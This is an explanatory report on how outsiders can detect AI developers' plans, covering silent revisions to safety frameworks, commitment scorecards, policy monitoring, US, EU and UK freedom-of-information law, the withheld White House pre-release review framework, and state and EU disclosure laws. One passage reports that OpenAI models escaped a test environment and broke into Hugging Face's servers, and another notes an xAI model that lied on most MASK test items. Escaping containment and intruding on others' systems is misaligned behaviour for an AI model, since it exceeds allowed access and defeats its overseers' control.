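Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. They agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material, but much less about whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent. Agreement on announcements was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most disagreements were about whether a mention was clear enough to count as a full announcement.

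The re-examination and a further review reduced the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The finding that developers fail to disclose most changes clearly is therefore more robust than any exact figure for the share of changes they never mention. That finding also depends on what counts as one change. When Zhu grouped changes by section of the document, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

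The small number of revisions also limits the findings. Developers left weakenings unmentioned more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight pairs, but OpenAI's revision contained only two strengthenings, and three others contained four each. Zhu also had no comparable figures from other regulated industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusual.

### Why silence does not prove intent

Zhu considers two sociological explanations for the omissions. The first, structural secrecy, comes from Diane Vaughan's study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In an organisation of specialists, each group knows about its own departures from the rules, but nobody sees them all together. At Larkfield, the invented developer, security staff might shorten a list of required audits while the policy team writes a changelog about a new risk committee. The changelog leaves out the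 audits because its writers never thought about them. Structural secrecy would produce many omissions, but it doesn't explain why they would favour the company.

The other explanation is decoupling, in which an organisation keeps the formal structure it shows outsiders separate from the work it does. Such an organisation would probably publicise the commitments it adds and say less about those it loosens. Zhu argues that the many vague, thematic announcements fit structural secrecy, while the greater silence about loosened commitments fits decoupling.

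The evidence for decoupling is suggestive at best, since the difference between weakenings and strengthenings almost disappears under the lenient standard. A company determined to hide its retreats would presumably leave them out, although describing a retreat with a word like "sharpened" may hide it just as well. Decoupling also does not require dishonesty, because the people who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures, as Zhu points out.

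A silent revision also differs from a hidden plan because the new text is public. It is usually closest to a change of plan that came after the original statement and that the company didn't point out. It can still give an investigator a lead. If a Larkfield executive cites the old commitment in February and the company publishes a weaker one in March, an investigator can reasonably ask when the company decided to change it.

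### Scoring companies on what they publish

Other researchers have compared developers' documents with an outside standard instead of with earlier versions. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turns the eight commitments that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024 into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest in discussion with colleagues.

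The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Their average there was 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its table, which differ on Palantir's score.

Some of these scores may be too low. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, but another company could have done so confidentially. Other scores may be too high. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically passed the questions about watermarking audio or images. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

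Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) set a much higher standard in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, and they drew their 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored only the twelve published frameworks, and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could have promised much more by using provisions already in other frameworks.

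SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether they were too generous.

OpenAI scored 83% in the White House study and 33% in this one, largely because the two studies used very different criteria. Neither figure measures how many of its promises OpenAI keeps. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may have stronger safeguards than it describes, or may publish strong commitments and ignore them. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually reports them. The researchers also scored whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, so a danger threshold could earn points even if the developer had set it too high to matter.

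Scores go out of date as well. The SaferAI team assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, before the company dropped its pause commitment. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. The rewrite will make existing assessments of that framework obsolete too.

A newer assessment tried to go beyond published documents by sending companies a questionnaire. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on the July 2026 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger action on AI risk. The index's reviewers gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and judged that all three, along with Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Only five of the nine companies completed the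 questionnaire, and those five could still choose what to reveal.

All these scores have a more basic problem as tools for detecting internal plans. A company could follow every commitment in its framework while planning something the framework doesn't cover, and its score would not change.

### Monitoring edits and broken promises

Twice a day, Open Terms Archive checks 56 policy documents from 12 generative AI services in the EU for changes, according to its page *GenAI EU*. This automated copying preserves wording that a company might later replace, though someone still has to decide whether an edit matters.

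The Midas Project, a nonprofit advocacy group, does more of that interpretation. Its AI Policy Watchtower records apparent violations of AI companies' safety policies and changes to those policies, including unannounced ones. In March 2025 the group noticed that Anthropic had removed several of its White House commitments from its website, apparently without notice (OODA Loop, *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*). However, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had since said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments. The deletion was therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had changed its plans.

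Individuals can catch changes too. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose). Fortune (2025) reported that Adler welcomed the update overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Zhu later coded a closely related change in the same revision as silent. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the framework as "a living document" that the company expects to keep updating, which warns readers that the text will change but doesn't help them find out what has changed.

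Monitors can also compare a policy with the products a company releases. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher of The Midas Project describes a rule that xAI published in August 2025, under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI defended the release by saying that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. The case is unusually clear because the rule and the score were both public, although the rule's scope is still disputed.

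Another of Gallagher's cases depends more on inference. In February 2026, Google released an upgraded version of its Deep Think system, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that the system ran on Gemini 3 Pro, that the existing evaluations applied, and that Google had also carried out further safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which is plausible but unproven. Gallagher could draw this inference only because Google had released the system and published its score.

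## Freedom-of-information laws

Freedom-of-information laws let members of the public request government records, though agencies can withhold those covered by an exemption (a legal ground for withholding a record). Some of these records come from AI developers, which write to officials about draft laws, sell them software, apply for building permits and hand over models for testing. Developers have less control over what ends up in government files than over what they publish in their policies. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers federal agencies, and each state has its own law for state and local bodies.

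### How a FOIA request proceeds

Suppose a reporter wants the emails in which Larkfield, the invented developer, told the US Commerce Department when it would release its next model. Anyone can file a request without giving a reason, but the request must describe the records well enough for staff to find them. The agency has 20 working days to respond, or 30 in unusual circumstances. A federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that by then the agency must have gathered and reviewed the records and told the requester what it will release, what it will withhold and why, though it can send the documents later.

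Agencies generally process requests in the order they arrive. A requester may ask for expedited processing, and the agency must decide within ten calendar days whether to grant it. To qualify, requesters usually have to show that their main work is informing the public and that the public needs the information urgently.

Staff then search the agency's files. If they find business information that Larkfield might consider confidential, they normally have to tell the company before releasing it. Larkfield can object to the release and sue to stop it. If only part of a document is exempt, staff must release the rest, as long as it makes sense on its own.

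If the agency refuses the request, the reporter can appeal within the agency and then sue. If the agency misses its deadline, the reporter can sue without appealing first. In court, the agency has to justify each withholding, usually with a Vaughn index, which describes every withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. The index is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 case in which the appeals court recognised that requesters could hardly argue about documents they had never seen. A judge may read the records in private but often relies on the index and on officials' sworn statements.

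### Why a company's own files are out of reach

FOIA applies only to agency records, a limit the Supreme Court applied strictly in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980). University doctors had used federal grants to study diabetes treatments, and their results suggested that a common drug was dangerous. Other doctors doubted the findings and requested the raw data under FOIA. The government had paid for the study, had a legal right to obtain the data and had relied on the published results. But it had never taken a copy of the data, so the court held that they were not agency records. Under a later ruling, the agency must have created or obtained the record and must control it when the request arrives.

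FOIA therefore does not cover Larkfield's board minutes, training schedules or internal messages, even if the company gets most of its revenue from government contracts. Under *Forsham*, it also matters how officials inspect a developer. If government testers read Larkfield's safety plans on a screen at its offices and take no copy, there may be nothing to request except their own notes.

Company information enters public files by five main routes.

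| Route | Records a public body may hold | What they could reveal | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Position papers, emails, notes of meetings | What the company wants from a law | Officials may keep no notes of a call |
| Contracts | Bids, prices, terms of use | Deals with governments | Commercial confidentiality, and classification of military work |
| Model testing | Test results, planned release dates, lists of early customers | Release plans and the abilities of unreleased models | National security and confidentiality |
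| Permits | Applications for land, water and power | Plans to expand computing capacity | Subsidiaries and secrecy agreements that hide the applicant |
| Incident reports | Accounts of accidents and security breaches | How the company uses models internally | Special exemptions, such as the one in California's AI law |

A plan to automate AI research, or to loosen a safety commitment, might never pass through any of these routes. Model testing comes closest to capturing such plans, because testers may see a model months before the public does, but that route has become more limited. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the Commerce Department's testing centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could affect public access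 to the centre's records as well as its independence, because FOIA covers some offices that serve the president but not the president's immediate staff.

### Four exemptions that matter most

FOIA has nine exemptions, and four of them account for most of the difficulty in obtaining records about AI developers.

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. Judges can review a classification, but they seldom overrule officials on what would damage national security.

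Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires or allows an agency to withhold. It often overlaps with Exemption 1. In a surveillance case summarised by the Department of Justice (2025), the judge found that both exemptions depended on whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. Even there, the intelligence office withheld only parts of one disputed record, a letter from two senators.

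Exemption 5 protects communications within and between agencies if the government could withhold them in a lawsuit. It covers advice officials gave before a decision, lawyers' advice to their clients, and communications with the president and the president's close advisers. Advice loses protection more easily once an agency adopts it as policy, because the public is entitled to know the rules an agency applies.

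Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from an outside party. Courts in Washington define trade secrets narrowly under FOIA. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4* describes a case in which a court held that health and safety data from clinical studies were not trade secrets because they were only tangentially connected to how the company made its product. By the same reasoning, safety test results for Larkfield's model might not be trade secrets, though they could still be confidential commercial information.

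The Supreme Court made that second category much wider in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received through the national food-aid programme. Under a rule dating from 1974, the department could withhold the figures only if it showed that releasing them would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and the lower courts found that it would not. The Supreme Court rejected the rule 6–3. The majority held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is necessary. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, would still have required some genuine harm.

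Before 2019, an official who wanted to withhold Larkfield's release date had to explain how rivals could use it. Now it may be enough that Larkfield keeps its release dates private and the government promised to keep this one confidential, as it does in a voluntary testing agreement with a confidentiality clause. Requesters have one counterargument, which is that a 2016 amendment lets agencies withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects. Courts have not fully settled how much of the old test this amendment restores.

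### How EU and UK law differ

The European Union and the United Kingdom also limit access to what public bodies hold, but they treat business secrets differently.

| | US: FOIA | EU: Regulation 1049/2001 | UK: Freedom of Information Act 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Almost anyone | EU citizens, and people and organisations based in the EU | Anyone |
| Whose records | Federal agencies | EU institutions, including the Commission, Parliament and Council | Government departments, councils, police, universities and many others |
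| First deadline | 20 working days | 15 working days | 20 working days |
| Commercial information | Exempt if it is a trade secret or confidential | Exempt if release would undermine commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires it | Exempt if it is a trade secret or release would be likely to harm commercial interests, unless the public interest favours release |
| Review of a refusal | The agency, then the courts | The institution, then the EU's General Court or the European Ombudsman | The public body, then the Information Commissioner and tribunals |

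Under EU and UK law, a requester can concede that a document is commercially sensitive and still argue that the public needs to see it. Exemption 4 of the US Act has no such balancing test. The European advantage is limited, because the EU's exceptions for public security and defence have no public-interest override, and the UK Act has a separate exemption for information supplied in confidence. A developer that gives test results to the UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, could rely on that exemption as well as the commercial one.

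The EU regulation covers documents that an institution receives as well as those it writes. A company's letter to the Commission is therefore open to requests once it arrives. One of the best-known documents about an AI developer's lobbying became public this way.

### OpenAI's lobbying on the EU AI Act

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license AI models above a certain level of capability. He then toured world capitals and repeatedly spoke in favour of regulation. In June, TIME magazine published documents obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests. They included a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent in September 2022 to EU officials drafting the AI Act.

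The draft law placed heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including human oversight. OpenAI argued that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk by default, although particular uses of them might. It also opposed an amendment that could have classified systems like ChatGPT as high-risk if they produced text that people might mistake for human writing. According to a Commission official's record, the company had raised similar concerns at an earlier meeting. TIME reported that several changes OpenAI had proposed later appeared in the text. The company replied that it had commented at policymakers' request and still supported the EU's goals.

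The papers easily pass the first three of the five tests for a real gap. They are authentic, since the Commission supplied them and OpenAI acknowledged sending the paper. OpenAI submitted it under its own name, so the author had authority. The company was already acting on the position when it sent the paper to officials.

The fourth test, which requires a statement on the same matter, is much harder to pass. Altman had asked for licences for very capable models, and OpenAI had asked the EU not to treat every general-purpose model as dangerous. A company could sincerely want both. The dates are also a problem, because eight months separate the paper from the Senate testimony, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. The fifth test would require evidence that OpenAI was still making the same case in Brussels in the spring of 2023.

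The papers are therefore evidence of the difference between official and operative goals, but they don't prove that OpenAI's support for regulation was false. Almost nobody objects to regulation in general, while the paper identified the clauses that OpenAI wanted to change. The papers also became public before EU legislators agreed the final text in December 2023, so they could still have influenced it.

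### Google's water use in The Dalles

Local records can be more revealing than national ones, because a data centre needs land, electricity and often a great deal of water, whatever it is used for. In 2021 Google wanted to build two more data centres in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon where it already had several. The Oregonian newspaper asked the city how much water the existing ones used. The city refused, calling the figure a trade secret. When the local district attorney ordered the city to release the records, it sued the newspaper to keep them secret.

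The city dropped the case in December 2022 and released ten years of figures. Google's data centres had used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water consumption, and their use had nearly tripled in five years. The city council had approved a water agreement for the expansion long before the figures were released.

These records measured past water consumption. Residents already knew that Google planned to expand, but they lacked a basis for judging how much water the expansion might need. The figures would not have shown which models Google meant to train there. Permits and utility records are good evidence of how much computing capacity a frontier developer is preparing and roughly when, but poor evidence of what that capacity is for.

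### The framework that the White House would not publish

The most important FOIA case about frontier developers so far concerns an arrangement between them and the US government. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and security. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, describes the order's main provisions in its *Complaint* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". They also had to create a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a covered model before its release. Selected "trusted partners" would then get the model before everyone else. The order separately created a clearinghouse, later named GOLD EAGLE, through which companies and agencies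 share information about software vulnerabilities.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic an export-control directive and gave it 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. According to Protect Democracy, the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model. The bureau first allowed Mythos 5 back only for trusted partners, whom it did not publicly name, and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. Protect Democracy also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to customers the government had vetted.

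In early August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Reports differ on how much the companies knew. Croatia's tportal cited an Axios report in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. Both reports could be true if the text changed after the draft.

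Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Axios. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) collects their accounts. The framework reportedly covers closed models whose abilities could threaten national security, but not open-source models. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict their own employees' access and log all use. If that is accurate, the framework regulates internal deployment for a month before each major release, under rules the public can't see.

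The secrecy also makes developers' own statements hard to check. In September, Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders could not tell what standard Astra had met. CBS noted that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose who took part.

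### From the August requests to the October refusal

On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the text of the framework, the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE, and each programme's participants and legal basis. It also requested expedited processing, a Vaughn index, and the release of any non-exempt parts of records.

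ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy treated this as a refusal to expedite and appealed. The Bureau of Industry and Security and the Treasury did not answer within the ten days allowed. The Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for the request to be delivered another way, which restarted its response period on 25 August.

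Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, three days before the ordinary deadline for the first three bodies, so its case for urgency rested on the right to expedited processing. It asked the court to order the bodies to complete their search by 15 September and to produce either the records or a Vaughn index by 30 September. Courts rarely issue such orders, but Protect Democracy cited several cases in which judges had set a date because the records would soon be useless. In one, the records concerned the legal justification for warrantless wiretapping, which Congress was then examining.

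The two sides reached an agreement in September. In a joint report to the court on the 15th, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that companies had received, documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October, ONCD sent a reply and index on behalf of all four defendants. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and was withholding all of them in full.

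Protect Democracy posted the letter and index, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises them.

| Withheld records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, including discussion of legal authority with Justice Department lawyers | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
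| 28 messages to AI companies, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

ONCD wrote that unauthorised disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". It relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for Exemption 3. It said Exemption 4 applied because the lists of trusted partners came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. It claimed Exemption 5 for communications with the president, internal deliberation and lawyers' advice. It also concluded that it could not reasonably separate any part of any record for release.

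The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* pointed out that the refusal came despite the September agreement. But narrowing a request usually speeds up processing and does not normally require an agency to give up its exemptions. No court ruling on the exemptions had been reported by early December 2026.

### How strong the government's claims are

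The government's general reasons for secrecy are understandable. A document explaining which abilities trigger a review, and how officials test for them, might help a hostile state or a developer that wanted to stay just below the threshold. Publishing a list of trusted partners would also reveal to hackers which organisations held an unreleased model. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reported that the White House has argued that parts of the process need to stay secret and that national security tests could involve classified information. According to tportal, officials were especially protective of the criteria for deciding which models are covered and the method for measuring their cyber abilities, which they would share only with developers and researchers who needed them.

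Protect Democracy answers that it never asked for the classified benchmarks. The executive order classified only the benchmarking process, and an unnamed official told Axios in August that documents being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy argues that the public needs to know who gets early access and why, because officials could otherwise favour particular companies. Congress was about to decide whether to renew the 2015 cybersecurity law on which GOLD EAGLE depends, and each new model was being handled under rules that nobody outside could examine. Companies left out of the August briefing had to decide whether to volunteer for a process whose terms they might not have seen.

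The claims over the framework itself look the most open to challenge. Exemption 1 requires proper classification, and the official's August remark suggests that the text was unclassified then. But the official may have meant only parts of it, and the classification rules have long allowed agencies to classify a document after someone requests it, if a senior official takes part.

It isn't obvious that Exemption 3 applies either. The 2015 law protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government, whereas the framework consists of rules that the government gave to companies. Under Exemption 5, the government would struggle to argue that a finished policy is part of its deliberations. Its better argument is the protection for presidential communications, which can cover final documents but has limits. In 2013, a federal judge in Washington ordered the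 release of a presidential directive on global development, partly because the government had circulated it widely and did not treat it as secret.

The government has a much stronger case for withholding the draft executive order, which is both a draft and a record of discussions with lawyers. This is a problem for Protect Democracy because the draft is the only record that the government identified on the legal authority for the two programmes. The same obstacle appeared in another case a week later, when the Justice Department refused to release a memo on whether the president could accept a jet from Qatar. The department cited presidential privilege among other grounds, and a White House official called this standard procedure (Associated Press' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026)).

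The 28 messages are an intermediate case. Exemption 4 covers only information obtained from outside the government, and officials wrote the messages, but names copied from a company's customer list would probably still qualify. Most companies keep such lists private, so *Argus Leader* helps the government. However, some lines in the 46 pages may not reveal a customer, and a judge might ask to see a few of the pages.

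### What the refusal revealed anyway

An index can be informative even when an agency releases nothing. This one confirmed that the framework exists as a seven-page document, gave its date, and showed that officials were clearing trusted partners from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished. So the government was deciding who could use unreleased models before it had finished the written rules, or at least this version of them.

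The index also indicates that developers had been giving the government confidential customer lists. A public body's files thus revealed an internal practice of AI companies, as FOIA's supporters would hope. But the index doesn't name the companies, so nobody can compare the practice with what a particular developer told its customers.

Protect Democracy asked for the GOLD EAGLE terms that companies received, but the index lists no such record. Perhaps the terms were never written down, or the search missed them. A requester can challenge the adequacy of a search in court, but usually has to show that particular records probably exist.

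Someone investigating release plans could compare the messages directly with the company's announcements. The messages would show which model a developer was preparing, who would get it first and on what date, and both sides were acting on that information. The same details make the messages valuable to competitors and hackers, so the records that would best pass the five tests are often among those that officials have most reason to withhold.

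### Delays and backlogs

Protect Democracy received its refusal 12 weeks after its request, which is fast by FOIA standards. It had lawyers, a lawsuit and a subject reporters were already covering. Officials first estimated that a response to the request for the memo on the Qatari jet would take several years, and the Justice Department answered only after two nonprofits sued. Democracy Forward, a legal nonprofit, asked four agencies in June and July 2025 for records about the use of AI in writing federal rules. It sued on 1 October, alleging that none had properly responded, according to Mintz's *AI Accountability and Governance in Focus* (2025).

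The federal government's backlog of overdue requests exceeded 200,000 at the end of fiscal 2023. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is a small office and accounts for a tiny share of the backlog. ONCD's *Office of the National Cyber Director Quarterly FOIA Report* (2025) recorded 280 overdue requests in the third quarter of fiscal 2025, when the office received 124 requests and processed 33. ONCD's *Office of the National Cyber Director Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) recorded 144 a year later, after a quarter in which the office received 13 and processed 110. The office had improved, though it also received far fewer new requests. At its 2026 pace, it would still need about four months to clear the backlog even if no new requests arrived.

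Agencies can also lose the capacity to answer records requests. In April 2025, a watchdog group sued over the closure of the FOIA office at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Law&Crime's *Trump-appointed judge allows lawsuit challenging FOIA office closure to move forward* reported that the judge declined to order the agency to restore the office while the case continued, but later allowed the claim to proceed. People who needed records from the agency had to wait in the meantime.

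These delays matter more for AI than for most subjects, because developers release new models every few months. Protect Democracy contrasted the government's silence with the response to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page account, and two outside groups published their own analysis of the models' records. The comparison makes voluntary disclosure look slightly better than it is, since OpenAI chose which groups to invite. But those groups reported on about 1,300 transcripts that no FOIA request could have obtained, because they came from inside a private company.

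### Whether officials write less down

Officials often complain that freedom-of-information laws make people afraid to write candidly. If they are right, some of the evidence the laws are meant to reveal might never be written down. The effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the memos that officials decided not to write.

Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover of University College London studied the UK Freedom of Information Act's effects on central government in a 2010 book that drew on interviews with officials, journalists and requesters. They found that the Act had made government more open, but found little evidence that it had made officials write less down. Senior politicians and civil servants insisted to a parliamentary committee reviewing the Act in 2012 that this effect was real, but the committee couldn't reach a firm conclusion. Interviews may understate the problem,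 since few officials would readily admit to avoiding records, while people who want a weaker law have a reason to exaggerate it.

The US Federal Reserve offers a case that is easier to measure. In 1993, members of its interest-rate committee learned that staff had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed then agreed to publish the transcripts after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage compared discussions before and after the change and found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. The study covers only one committee, and other things may have changed in the same years. Still, the members faced disclosure only after five years, while an official's email to a developer could appear in a newspaper much sooner.

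Avoiding a written record is even easier when senior people deal directly with each other. During the Covid-19 pandemic, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen exchanged text messages with Pfizer's chief executive while the EU was buying vaccines. The New York Times requested the messages, and the Commission replied that it did not have them. In May 2025, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had not credibly explained why it did not have them, but the messages could not be recovered because nobody had kept them.

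In April 2026, US Justice Department lawyers concluded that the law requiring presidents to preserve their records was unconstitutional. A federal judge disagreed in May and ordered White House staff to comply. Law&Crime's *Judge blocks trump admin from completely disregarding Presidential Records Act* reported that the judge found a substantial risk that the government was no longer preserving some records, including electronic ones made on personal devices. If a developer's chief executive settles the terms of a model's release by messaging a presidential adviser's personal phone, the developer may have the only lasting copy.

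## Disclosure duties under AI laws

AI disclosure laws require developers to write documents and either publish them or send them to a regulator, whereas a freedom-of-information request can obtain only what a public body already holds. The most important of these laws for frontier developers are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, which has a Code of Practice on how to comply. All three deal mainly with how a company manages severe risks, and much less with what it intends to build.

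### Why California chose transparency

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill on frontier models. According to a bill analysis for the California State Legislature, he then convened experts to draft a policy framework. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, argued that developers know far more about their models' dangers than governments do, and that legislators need this information to write sensible rules. It cited the tobacco and oil industries, where companies had evidence of harm long before the public saw it. If developers published their safety practices, outside researchers could check their claims and regulators could compare companies.

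The experts did not think companies' own accounts would be enough, and also favoured independent assessment, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Philip Morris's published research on cigarette additives shows why, since only internal documents revealed that the method had changed. SB 53 includes incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but it only requires large developers to describe their approach to independent assessment and sets no minimum.

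### Which developers the laws cover

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law took effect in January 2026.

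The RAISE Act has the same thresholds but takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer could breach it in December 2026. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and the final amendment on 27 March 2026 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). That amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. The state has already opened a portal where large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and adds a requirement for independent audits.

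The EU sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, for models deployed there. A developer can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies (Kodama and Chen, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta declined and must show compliance by other adequate means. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

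No federal measure had displaced the state laws by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. Neither the order nor the policy statement is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out.

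Congress could change these duties quickly, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of what SB 53 and RAISE require. In November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a rewrite that would keep more protective state laws in force, but she had not released the full text.

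*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued for a single national standard, partly because inconsistent rules are hard on small businesses. That concern applies less to SB 53 and RAISE, whose heaviest duties cover only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that even a three-year ban on state rules would be "a lifetime in AI".

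### What the public sees and what regulators see

| Information | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Full text to the Commission's AI Office; a public summary only where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Changes to the framework | Public within 30 days, with a justification | Public within 30 days, with a justification | To the AI Office, with a log of what changed and why |
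| Model report | Public by the time of release | Public by the time of release | Full report to the AI Office; a public summary on the same condition as above |
| Serious incidents | To the Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days | To an office of the state's financial regulator, usually within 72 hours | To the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days |
| Risk from internal deployment | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every quarter | Confidential summaries to the same office, normally every quarter | To the AI Office, as part of the model report |

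Under both state laws, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The definition covers only harm that results from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

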